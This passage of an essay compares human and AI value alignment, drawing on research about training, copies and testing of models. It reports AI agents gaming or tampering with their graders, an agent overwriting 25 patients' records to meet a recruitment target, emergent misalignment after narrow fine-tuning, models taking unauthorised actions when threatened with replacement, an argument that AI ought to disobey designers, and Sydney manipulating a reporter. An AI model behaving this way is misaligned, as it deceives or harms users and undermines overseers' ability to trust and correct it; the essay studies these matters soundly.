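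Alex Turner made a corresponding argument about values in 2022. The genome can't directly specify a desire for a daughter's happiness, because each brain forms its own concepts of a daughter and of happiness, and their location in the brain isn't fixed in advance. It can specify cruder things, such as pleasure at a sweet taste or distress at pain, and the rest has to be learned from experience. On this view, human values are what a learning process produces when it receives crude rewards in a particular environment, which is much more like training a model.

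The two comparisons lead to different expectations.

- If evolution is the better guide, a model's aims may have little to do with the score its developers used. The difference would stay hidden until the model had options that it lacked in training, as people did before contraception.
- If a lifetime is the better guide, a model's aims should resemble what training repeatedly rewarded, and more examples of considerate behaviour should produce more consideration. Its faults would be more like those of a bad upbringing, such as prejudices and habits that appear only in some settings.

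*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope would bar evolution from the discussion, even as an illustration. It argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same. The objection seems right, but it only goes so far. Contraception shows that people's aims can differ from what evolution selected for. One such case is enough to refute the claim that this can't happen, but it doesn't tell us how often it does.

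Part of the contraception argument also holds under the lifetime comparison. Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour, so selection had little opportunity to favour one over the other. A childhood can leave a child's aims similarly unsettled, because parents can reward only the honesty they can check, just as training can score only observed behaviour. On either comparison, rewards don't determine which aim the learner acquires when different aims would produce the same behaviour in training. But the lifetime comparison removes the reason to expect the learner's aims to end up very far from the ones the trainer rewarded.

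Brennan and colleagues give another reason not to put too much weight on the difference between selection and learning. Their mathematical model compares an agent that learns from experience with a population of agents that never learn but reproduce when their fixed behaviour succeeds. If the population starts with the right mixture of behaviours, it follows exactly the same path on average as the learning agent. However, selection in this model acts directly on behaviour, whereas natural selection acts on it indirectly, through genes and a long period of learning, and Pope's objection is about that indirect route.

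### How long socialisation lasts

Brennan and colleagues built the model to find out when an agent would learn human trade-offs and when it would lose them. Many copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule. In each generation, the environment rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, and the others disappear.

Suppose people reward the task 80% of the time and the rule otherwise. A copy that always does the task has the best individual chance of reward, but if every copy does this, the population dies out the first time people reward the rule. If a share *f* of the copies does the task, the rest follow the rule, and people reward the task with probability *p*, the population's long-run growth depends on *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*), which is highest when *f* = *p*. With two offspring for each successful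 copy, an 80/20 split grows by about 21% a generation, a 95/5 split grows by about 5%, and an even split doesn't grow.

The same formula covers strict rules. If people never reward the task in some situation, *p* is zero there, and the best share of copies doing the task is also zero. An agent that only counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation will therefore approach a compromise where people compromise and a firm rule where they hold one, without being told which situations call for which. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialisation when the rewards come from people.

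The trouble begins if developers later train the agent in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task got done. Suppose the agent began with no leaning either way, and people have never rewarded breaking the rule in a given situation. After *h* lessons from people and *n* lessons in the sandbox, the share of copies that break the rule in that situation is (1 + *n*)/(2 + *h* + *n*). The share reaches one half when *n* equals *h*, so after a hundred lessons from people, it takes a hundred sandbox lessons for half the copies to break the rule. Violations start much sooner, because a small share of the copies breaks the rule even before the sandbox training, and each sandbox lesson increases that share.

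| What the agent remembers | Lessons from people | Sandbox lessons until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox lessons until an inspector who checks one copy each time has probably seen a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lesson equally | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Every lesson equally | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Every lesson equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Mostly recent lessons | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Mostly recent lessons | Any number, however large | At most 7 | At most 5 |

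With each lesson, the forgetful agent in the last two rows moves a tenth of the way towards whatever that lesson rewarded. A long and careful upbringing gives such an agent almost no protection, and the agent behaves well only while people keep rewarding good conduct.

Human trade-offs persist in this model if later training also rewards the rule, or if the agent keeps its whole record and the contrary training is short. The 80/20 result also depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced an independent chance of reward, always doing the task would produce the fastest growth. The agent learns only what people reward, which may differ from what they ought to reward.

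Small neural networks behaved similarly. Brennan and colleagues gave each network about 139 lessons from simulated human judgments in each of 144 situations, and then about 21 in the sandbox. A network that learned to predict which action people would reward, and kept rehearsing its whole history, broke firm rules 12% of the time after the sandbox lessons. Without rehearsal, such networks broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox lessons.

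Another network learned to repeat whichever of its own actions had earned a reward. With full rehearsal, it never broke the firm rules in the sandbox. But it hadn't learned the human compromises, because in each situation it settled on whichever action people rewarded more often. An agent can therefore retain what it learned from its upbringing and still have learned the wrong thing.

Brennan and colleagues also consider building a rule in from the start, as a strong initial leaning that experience can barely change. This resembles the inherited aversion to harm in Baldi and Segerie's list. A leaning equivalent to 10,000 earlier lessons cuts the expected number of violations over 139 encounters from 4.5 to 0.014. But if the designer is wrong and people actually reward the forbidden action one time in twenty, a population that can never take it dies out after twenty encounters on average.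 Brennan and colleagues recommend building in only the rules designers are sure of and leaving the rest to learning.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In a real model, a bad lesson about one thing can affect conduct elsewhere, unlike in the counting agent, which keeps a separate record for each situation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The training had nothing to do with ethics or people. Yet about a fifth of the model's answers to a set of unrelated open questions were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

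In the same experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the users openly asked for it for a computer security class. This copy did not develop the broad misbehaviour, so the code alone can't explain it. The result seems to depend on what sort of assistant would give such an answer, since a helpful assistant might supply flawed code for a class but only a malicious one would slip it into a stranger's program.

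Later experiments support the finding. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, including in very small models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025, cited by Brennan and colleagues) trained models to exploit coding tests, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. Telling the models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, much as the security class did.

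In the 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made a model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and narrow training can shift which one it imitates. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

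People may well generalise in this way, as when a trainee who learns to cheat customers starts to lie at home, but the experiments are not evidence about people. They do limit what we can conclude from the counting model, because an agent that has had a thousand good lessons about one rule may still unlearn that rule after a few bad lessons about something else.

### Wei Dai's human safety problems

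In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued that many of the safety problems of machine learning have counterparts in people. Human brains consist partly of learning systems, and evolution built them without foresight, so it would be surprising if they had none of the faults common in machine learning. Dai had assumed that people misjudge only rare and strange cases, but the comparison led him to suspect that human values make sense only in a small range of possible situations, and that people judge badly in many others. If so, an AI system that faithfully served its user could still be unsafe, because it would act on her bad judgements too.

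Dai argues that someone's values can be mistaken, even though they are the standard for what she wants, because her reactions in unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and a random reaction doesn't deserve to count as what she really values. One objection is that people can reason explicitly, notice that a case is strange, and slow down. Explicit reasoning has also worked in settings very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but thinks they often fail together, as when someone reasons towards what she already wants to believe.

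People also disagree about whether to trust theory or gut feeling when the two conflict. If, according to a theory of history, a better society requires killing a class of people, the gut feeling that this is monstrous is more trustworthy than the theory. But Dai imagines a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious, and few people have reliable gut feelings about whether they may switch the game off.

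Under distributional shift, a learner has to extend what it learned to cases unlike those it trained on, where nobody has corrected its guesses. Brennan and colleagues measured this in their networks by raising the value of the task to twice its highest level in training, in situations where people had never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks that repeated their own rewarded actions had kept the rule perfectly within the training range, but they broke it 69% to 83% of the time at the new level. Two networks that predicted what people would reward broke it only 8% or 9% of the time. A third network of that kind, which also received a signal marking the situations with a firm rule, broke it 43% of the time.

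People probably share this mechanism, since they also have to generalise from a limited past. The corrupting effect of power is a less certain example. Suppose a clerk never takes bribes but starts taking them when she becomes a minister. She may be facing subtle favours that she never learned to judge, which would be distributional shift. Or she may have wanted the money all along and refused bribes only because her manager would have dismissed her. In that case she takes them now because the penalty has gone, not because her values failed to generalise. Her behaviour is the same either way, but better training cases would help with the first problem, and oversight of ministers with the second.

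**Reward hacking and addiction.** A drug can produce a feeling of reward without the things that normally produce it, such as food or company. Similarly, an AI system can raise its score without doing its task. Brennan and colleagues describe an example from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

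Both in drug addiction and in a model that cheats on a score, learning strengthens whatever triggers the reward signal, whether or not the signal still means what it used to. Much of addiction has no obvious machine counterpart, though. An addict may suffer withdrawal, and she may hate her addiction and try to stop, because she has values that the drug didn't replace. A model also usually receives no more scores after training, so if it goes on cheating, that is more like a habit than a craving.

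**Adversarial inputs and manipulation.** An attacker can make a classifier name the wrong object by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. The attacker often finds the change by calculating how each pixel affects the output. A fraudster who persuades a widow to send him her savings also finds an input that produces the wrong response, but he relies on her trust, loneliness and hope of seeing him. The two cases have mostly that description in common. The classifier fails on images almost identical to ones it handles well, whereas most small changes to an ordinary request for money would not fool the widow.

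Attacks on language models are more like the fraud. A user may claim to be a doctor in an emergency to get information the model would otherwise refuse to give. The plea may work partly because pretraining text is full of people responding to such pleas. If so, the similarity goes beyond wording. But unlike a fraudster, who usually gets only one attempt with each victim, an attacker can rehearse on the same model as often as he likes.

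Dai worried most about how the two sets of problems could interact. An AI system better than any fraudster at finding persuasive arguments could change people's values on purpose, and a well-meaning one could change them by accident, by offering new technologies and choices faster than people can form sensible views about them. One proposal is to have AI systems learn from people who live in safe conditions and meet new experiences only when they are ready for them. Such people might still misjudge lives they haven't lived. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding until he volunteered to undergo it, and then quickly changed his mind.

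Even a system whose actual goal is to follow its user's values faces this difficulty when she has no settled view on a question. It could decide for her and choose something she would have rejected, or it could ask her and explain the question in a way that determines what she comes to value.

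## Differences between people and machines that limit the comparison

Whether AI poses a special problem of value depends on what we compare it with. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) compares it with earlier technology, which could also serve good or bad values. For example, planners in Atlanta routed a motorway that the mayor described as a boundary between white and Black communities. A biased hiring program raises much the same concern, so the problem is partly an old one.

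Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that AI differs from other technologies because it combines intelligence with autonomy and is hard to understand. A trained system can find solutions that its designers never thought of, and they often can't say why it chose them. This makes AI harder to control, but it also lets designers give it a richer set of values. We can only ask whether a car's designers were compassionate, but we can sensibly ask whether an AI system is compassionate itself, based on how it would act across a wide range of circumstances.

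Like AI systems, people act on their own, surprise whoever trained them and struggle to explain their choices. These traits separate AI from a motorway, but they make it more like an employee. AI differs from an employee in other ways, not all of which make alignment harder.

### Shared bodies and social emotions

A new babysitter knows what a burn feels like, so nobody has to tell her to keep the baby away from the stove. She feels pity when the baby cries, and she would be ashamed if the parents came home and found the baby alone. The parents have the same feelings, which helps them predict what she would do in an emergency they never discussed.

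A language model has no human body, but it is trained on a great deal of writing about people who have one. In an essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text. This makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations, though a model could also learn what honesty is without being motivated by it.

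*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of this kind between knowing and doing. The researchers gave AI agents tasks in which breaking a rule would help meet a performance target. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One agent decided that the results of 25 patients just above the cut-off might be data entry errors and overwrote them. When later asked to judge their own runs, the models often called them unethical.

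A clerk who forged 25 medical records would probably be frightened beforehand and ashamed afterwards, and those feelings stop many people from starting. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents misbehaved because they lacked such feelings. None of the twelve models had a body, yet their rates of misconduct ranged from 0% to 62.8%.

Models also miss some of what people take for granted. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 25 models with the choices of ten people in each of about 2,300 everyday dilemmas. Even where people strongly agreed, some of the most capable models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. For example, models tended to encourage expressing emotion where most people preferred to stay composed.

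The lack of a shared biology makes AI alignment harder on the whole, because developers have to deliberately produce traits that parents can assume a babysitter already has. It also has some advantages. People inherit envy, vengefulness and a preference for their own relatives, which developers have no reason to want in a machine, although a model can learn to imitate these traits from its training text.

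### Carlsmith's argument about power

People can restrain one another partly because nobody is much stronger than everyone else. A shopkeeper who cheats will lose customers, and voters can remove a minister who takes bribes. These checks work even on people with bad values.

In an earlier essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks what happens without them. He takes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human value is fragile, and extends it to people.

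1. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations and disagree about extreme ones.
2. An agent with enormous power that optimises as hard as it can will bring about an extreme situation.
3. So if its values differ even slightly from ours, the result may be almost worthless by our standards.
4. Other people's values also differ slightly from ours.
5. So another person with that much power should worry us too.

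Carlsmith illustrates the fourth step with two kinds of utilitarian. One wants as much happiness as possible, and the other only wants as little suffering as possible. They have similar genes and brains, and they may give to the same charities and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it.

Carlsmith says that nobody has defended the claim that people would all come to agree if they reflected for long enough, and he finds it suspiciously convenient. He still expects that a great many people would do far better than a machine with arbitrary goals. The argument that everyone else is as dangerous as such a machine would also require each of us to distrust our own future self, who might have changed her mind after reading a book, so he suggests that something in its premises needs softening.

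Imagine that an ordinary, decent person, such as a district nurse, gains the power to bring about anything she can describe. She first gets rid of malaria, and hardly anyone objects. Then two countries ask her for the same valley, a couple refuse treatment for their daughter on religious grounds, and her brother wants his ex-wife back. She will get some of these decisions wrong, and nobody can overrule her. Few people will even tell her she is wrong, because they know what she could do to them.

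The world the nurse produces would probably not be worthless. The argument applies only to an agent that reduces its values to a single measure and maximizes it. The nurse, by contrast, thinks people should run their own lives, asks her friends for advice, and may well decide to give most of the power away. Her mistaken ideas about happiness will do limited damage as long as she behaves like this, but they would be much more dangerous if she ordered a machine to make everyone as happy as possible.

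Giving her the power would still be a mistake, because nobody could correct her errors or stop her if power changed her. The example therefore supports Carlsmith's conclusion better than it supports the claim that value is fragile. He also comes to see the problem as largely about the balance of power, but he warns that several powerful AI systems might check one another perfectly well and still leave people with nothing. Agents with good values need at least enough power to protect themselves.

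One reader of the essay objected that if sharing the world with powerful beings whose values differ from ours were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. The objection seems right about newcomers who trade with us and obey the same laws. But the reader makes an exception for AI systems that are warlike or band together against people, and those are the cases that worry Carlsmith.

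AI alignment becomes harder to the extent that AI systems become much more powerful than the people around them, because the two are no longer equals. The closest human case is dictators, whom people haven't aligned very well. An assistant that its operator can still switch off is closer to the shopkeeper than to the nurse.

### How human-like a safe AI has to be

In a later essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith considers how much it matters if an AI system's motivations are strange. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training produces a complicated mix of alien drives, and that humanity would not survive a superintelligence with such drives. Carlsmith grants that the drives may well be alien and, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous.

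Carlsmith argues that developers can aim for an AI system that follows instructions and refuses to lie, resist shutdown or seize power, rather than one they would trust to run the universe. Such a system has to recognise and reject certain actions, which should tolerate more error than choosing the best possible future. He compares this to recognising a cat in a photograph, as opposed to creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat will usually do for recognising one, but could easily spoil an attempt to create that image.

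Carlsmith imagines two people, Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty but disagree about some far-fetched cases. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, their disagreement alone doesn't give you much reason to distrust Bob there. He then imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. The system can still be safe if the two concepts also match wherever it could do serious harm.

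Carlsmith raises several problems for his own proposal. A system motivated both to make money for its owner and to avoid lying has a reason to look for a harmful plan that involves no lies. Its aversion to lying must also be strong enough to restrain it, but not so strong that it becomes useless. These problems would remain even if its concept of honesty were entirely human. Alien motivations add to them by making it harder for people to predict how the system will handle a new case.

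Carlsmith's argument shows that a lack of human feelings matters less in an assistant than in a ruler. He takes some comfort from how well current models handle unfamiliar cases, but their performance is weaker evidence about much more capable systems. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI to turn down power if it has strange drives.

### A million people and a million copies

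Suppose a million bookkeepers each have a 0.1% chance of falsifying the accounts when a certain opportunity comes up. If they act independently, about 1,000 will do it. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32, so the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100.

If a million copies of one model replaced these people, and all the copies shared a disposition that had a 0.1% chance of being bad, the expected number of failures would still be 1,000. But there would be a 99.9% chance that no copy fails and a 0.1% chance that all million do. The standard deviation would be about 31,600, roughly a thousand times larger than if the people failed independently.

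A 0.1% chance of cheating means something different for a group of bookkeepers than for copies of one AI model. For the bookkeepers, it is roughly the share who will cheat, while for the copies, it is how likely we think it is that the model they share will cheat. If each copy instead failed at random one time in a thousand, the copies as a group would behave like the bookkeepers.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they work with different prompts and customers. Suppose the model may have a flaw that shows up only in some contexts, and that each copy's context is independent of the others'. In the table, every copy's overall chance of failure stays at 0.1%.

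| Share of contexts where the flaw shows | Chance that the model has the flaw | Failures if it does | Correlation between two copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 31,600 |
| 65% | 0.15% | 650,000 | 0.65 | 25,500 |
| 10% | 1% | 100,000 | 0.10 | 9,950 |
| 1% | 10% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 32 |

The last row matches the case of the independent bookkeepers. In this example, even a correlation of 0.1 means a 1% chance of 100,000 failures.

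Giving copies of a model different prompts sometimes makes their errors much less correlated and sometimes makes little difference. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had copies of one model act as various medical specialists and diagnose patients. The copies' errors correlated at 0.69 when they had the same role and randomness setting, and at 0.65 when both differed. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave copies the roles of sceptic and advocate in tests of whether evidence supported a claim. Their errors correlated at 0.98 on one set of examples and 0.29 on another.

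People's errors are correlated too. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, while the errors of three models from different companies correlated at 0.77 on average. A million bookkeepers who learned from the same bad textbook would also make the same mistake. These figures come from ordinary errors, and rare misconduct may be more or less correlated, so we can't tell from them which row of the table applies to it.

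Context can change how a model behaves. In one pair of nearly identical tasks that described the AI's role differently, Li and colleagues found misconduct in 66.7% of runs of one task and 4.5% of runs of the other. *EigenBench* (2025) gave five models the same five personas and scored their values. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the scores, and the model 21%.

Copies of a model that share a context will tend to change together. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare countries while writing different kinds of text, such as a news article or a video script. The kind of text changed the answers far more than rewording the question did, and the changes were systematic. For example, every model shifted towards poorer countries, relative to its own average, when writing a video script. A million copies spread over five kinds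 of task may therefore behave more like five groups than a million individuals.

A single event can also put all the copies in the same context. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found in experiments that conflicts and threats made models more likely to take unauthorised actions. If a company tells every copy on the same morning that it will be replaced, they all face that threat at once.

Copies of a model can have a large effect even when none of them fails. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model asked repeatedly recommended the same action more than 91% of the time on average. If a million people ask the same model about such a dilemma, most will therefore get the same advice, whereas asking their friends would give them a mix. Switching to another company's model may not add much variety, since ten models from different families still agreed at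 least 83% of the time.

Copies of a model are also worse at checking one another than people are, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had one model read the same document repeatedly and combined its reports as if they were independent. With one report, the stated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports, the range was much narrower and contained the true value only 26% of the time.

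A firm could buy its auditor from another developer, which should reduce shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), when different models estimated quantities, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

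Copying has the advantage that a developer who notices a flaw in one copy can correct them all, while nobody can retrain a million bookkeepers overnight. Copying therefore makes AI alignment a different kind of problem, with fewer but much larger failures. This is worse if harm grows faster than the number of copies that fail. For example, a million false sets of accounts on the same day could bring down banks, while a thousand would be a nuisance.

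### Testing, inspecting and editing a model

A developer can put a model through the same temptation a hundred times, wiping its memory after each attempt, and can vary one detail at a time to find out what makes the difference. An employer can't do this with a job applicant. This is probably the greatest advantage AI alignment has over human alignment.

The number of tests still matters. Li and colleagues ran forty scenarios in two versions each, and Claude Opus 4.7 did nothing wrong in any of them. They calculate that its true failure rate could still be nearly 9%. At the same level of confidence, it would take about 3,700 scenarios without a failure to bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, the rate in the bookkeeping example. A developer could run that many, but the scenarios would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. Baum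 and colleagues doubt that anyone can check the second condition from behaviour alone.

Researchers can also look inside a model, as OpenAI's did when they found the pattern associated with morally dubious characters. Carlsmith cites such discoveries as evidence that models use some human concepts, though he notes that researchers are more likely to notice patterns they can understand. Asking a model to describe itself is less useful, because Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often described themselves as cautious and then recommended impulsive actions.

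Retraining can correct a model's bad behavior, but sometimes only partly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) trained models to misbehave and then trained them to behave well again. A misalignment score based on the models' self-descriptions rose from 0.04 to 0.53 and then fell to 0.19, so retraining removed about 70% of the increase. Few people with a bad habit can change that much after one course of training, although self-descriptions are weak evidence of behavior.

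### Education, indoctrination and training

Editing a person's values would usually be wrong, even if we could do it. We do let teachers change what pupils value, so we need some way to tell education from indoctrination. We can distinguish them fairly well by whether pupils consent, are given reasons and are free to dissent. For example, a school that wants its pupils to care about the poor is educating them if it describes how poor people live, argues for helping them, and gives good marks to a pupil who argues against it, but indoctrinating them if it makes them recite slogans and punishes anyone who asks a question.

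Consent is the least useful of these tests for children, since nobody consents to her own upbringing. Reasons sometimes come later too, as when a parent stops a toddler from biting long before she can explain why to the child. This is still education because the reasons do come, and the child may eventually reject them. Consent matters much more for an adult. She can sign up for an ethics course, but her employer may not drug her to make her more loyal.

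Preference training would fail all these tests. The model doesn't consent to the training, which changes it without giving it reasons and can remove any disagreement it has. If the model has no interests, this is no more wrong than revising a document. It would then be acceptable for developers to use methods that would be seriously wrong to use on a person, which makes AI alignment easier.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, ask what would follow if an AI system had interests. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that is almost certainly conscious. The company that makes her monitors her thoughts, tricks her into believing she has been released, and deletes her belief that people shouldn't dominate AI systems. These kinds of inspection, testing and editing make models easier to align than people, but when done to Emma they look like surveillance,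 deception and brainwashing.

Emma might say she is happy to be watched and to work without pay. Bradley and Saad reply that her agreement counts for little if the company produced it by deceiving and brainwashing her. We would say the same of someone who praised a cult after growing up in it.

One could respond that a maker has to give a new mind some values, and that no earlier self exists for those values to override. LaCroix's claim that a machine has no inherent values would support this. The argument works fairly well for a system's first training, which resembles an upbringing, but much less well for later retraining, when the system may already have settled aims.

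The company could argue that Emma's life is good overall, and that she wouldn't exist without the treatment. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. You can't excuse stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that you once got her a pay rise. The company could also argue that the treatment prevents something worse, such as an unsafe emulation or a crueller competitor. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of this too, because people have often used such reasoning to justify harming outsiders for the good of their own group. They don't claim that it's impossible to align a system like Emma ethically.

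The freedom to dissent is the hardest part to extend to a powerful system. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are moral truths and an AI system is a genuine moral agent, it ought to disobey designers whose values are wrong. Its dissent could then protect us from our mistakes, but the system could also be mistaken, and we might have no way to tell.

A developer could let an AI system object without letting it act on its objections, much as a citizen may campaign against a tax but still has to pay it. The developer could record the objections, answer them with reasons, and avoid training the system to stop objecting. This would make training more like education. It probably wouldn't be enough for a being like Emma, because a citizen can also vote and leave the country. If AI systems had interests like hers, developers would have to give up some of their easiest methods, and copying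 a system would multiply any wrong they did to it.

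## Whether machines can be aligned with people who disagree

A developer who can test, copy and retrain a model still has to decide whose wishes it should serve. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks AI researchers have mostly avoided this decision. He imagines a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't please all five all the time, and a human butler in a quarrelsome family would have much the same problem.

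Miller finds such conflicts at every level of social organisation. Suppose an army buys an AI system to advise a platoon. The procurement office wants victory with few avoidable casualties, but the lieutenant also wants a promotion and the soldiers want to get home. The civilians nearby, whom nobody has consulted, have interests too. Miller concludes from game theory that no single agent can act on the collective interest of a group whose members want different things. He makes an exception only for pure coordination, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

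Henry Lieberman, a research scientist at MIT, says that the AI alignment problem reduces to the human one. He thinks people can only program AI in their own image, so human faults will reappear in it. If people learned to cooperate instead of competing, he expects benevolent AI would follow without extra work.

### Whether people have to agree first

Agreement among people wouldn't be enough to align machines, though Lieberman's claim requires it to be. Everyone at a school could agree on what good teaching is, and a developer could still train a tutoring model on test scores because nobody knows how to measure the rest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that even if people specified their intentions precisely, a system would also need an accurate picture of its situation. Programs also have faults that they don't inherit from people. They do arithmetic without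 mistakes, but they misread images altered too slightly for a person to notice.

Miller's argument needs only the weaker claim that machines can't be aligned until people agree. This tacitly assumes that an aligned system must satisfy everyone. Miller mentions people who want humanity to die out, so by this standard even a system that refused to help kill everyone would be misaligned, a conclusion few people would accept.

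*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that human values conflict and don't define a single, unchanging target, but holds that people can test a system's alignment once somebody has chosen a target. The household robot might be aligned with the mother's instructions or with a set of house rules, even while the family went on arguing. Korinek and Balwit's social alignment doesn't require unanimity either.

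Miller's conclusion from game theory also seems too strong. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £300 for a bicycle and the seller would accept anything over £200. The buyer wants a lower price and the seller wants a higher one, but both gain from any price between £200 and £300, so a mediator who found one would serve them both. She couldn't get each of them the best possible price, but mediators aren't expected to do that.

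Many alignment researchers start with a single user because they think that case contains most of the difficulty. Miller disagrees, and points out that recommendation engines already learn one person's preferences fairly well. But the engines mostly learn what that person clicks on, which may be far from what is good for them or what they would want on reflection.

Miller is more convincing about power. A robot that serves only the mother may be perfectly aligned with her, but the other four still have to live with it. He fears that whoever controls a system's design and training will control everybody else, which is the danger on what LaCroix calls the principals axis. The single-user reply shows that alignment is possible without agreement, but not that anyone besides the user should welcome such alignment.

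### One person with conflicting wishes

A single user can also want incompatible things. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar model a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns those goals into action. "What the user wants" could then mean the outcome of the process or the goals of the parts. They complain that researchers usually choose between these without noticing, and each choice has a drawback.

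One option is to align a system with the outcome a person asks for. Suppose she asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. She also cares about her friends, family, sport and art, and she would probably get more done, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about them. A system that follows the request has a reason to make her stop. It may understand that she wouldn't want this, but she didn't mention it. A clever enough system might also learn to change her so that she approves of the system more.

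Alternatively, the system could serve the parts directly and replace her way of reaching decisions with a better one. Suppose she asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The system simulates years of her thinking, concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, and books a holiday bad enough to make them break up. It could be right about her, but it would be overruling her decision to stay with him in favour of one she might have made.

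A developer could also train a model on everything about a person, including her beliefs and how she makes decisions, and then make the model more capable. Kulveit and Hadshar think this happens by default when developers ignore the problem. The results are hard to predict because some of her wishes may be easier to represent than others. For example, a more capable model might pursue her wish for a higher salary much more effectively than her wish to be a good friend, which would change the balance between them.

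People also have to decide which of a friend's conflicting wishes to follow. Suppose a man asks a friend to hide his cigarettes and then begs for them the next morning. She will probably refuse, because he told her in advance which wish to follow. If he still wants them back a month later, she will probably return them. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that such wishes about wishes solve the problem in general, because they can conflict too, and there may be many stable ways to resolve those conflicts. They seem right about someone torn between a career and having children. An AI assistant could still do what the friend does in easier cases and ask questions in harder ones.

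If a developer never decides how to treat conflicting wishes, almost any behaviour can count as aligned with some of them. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love to a New York Times reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably didn't want to leave her, but Kulveit and Hadshar point out that he did want a shocking story, which Sydney gave him.

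### A score for misalignment in a group

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, agree with Miller that solving AI alignment requires first grappling with how to align people. They propose measuring a group's misalignment on a question as the chance that two agents drawn at random from the group hold conflicting goals. The agents can be people or machines. If *a* of the *n* agents hold one goal and *b* hold another that conflicts with it, the score is 2*ab*/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

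Suppose ten neighbours disagree about whether to put a wheelchair ramp at the entrance of their building. Ten people make 45 pairs. If five want the ramp and five don't, 25 of those pairs conflict, so the score is 25/45, or 0.56. If only one neighbour wants it, nine pairs conflict and the score is 0.20. The table shows how the score changes when machines are added to the group.

| Against the ramp | For the ramp | Conflicting pairs | All pairs | Score |
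|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 5 people | 25 | 45 | 0.56 |
| 9 people | 1 person | 9 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 9 people and 2 machines | 1 person | 11 | 66 | 0.17 |
| 9 people and 90 machines | 1 person | 99 | 4,950 | 0.02 |
| 9 people | 1 person and 100 machines | 909 | 5,995 | 0.15 |

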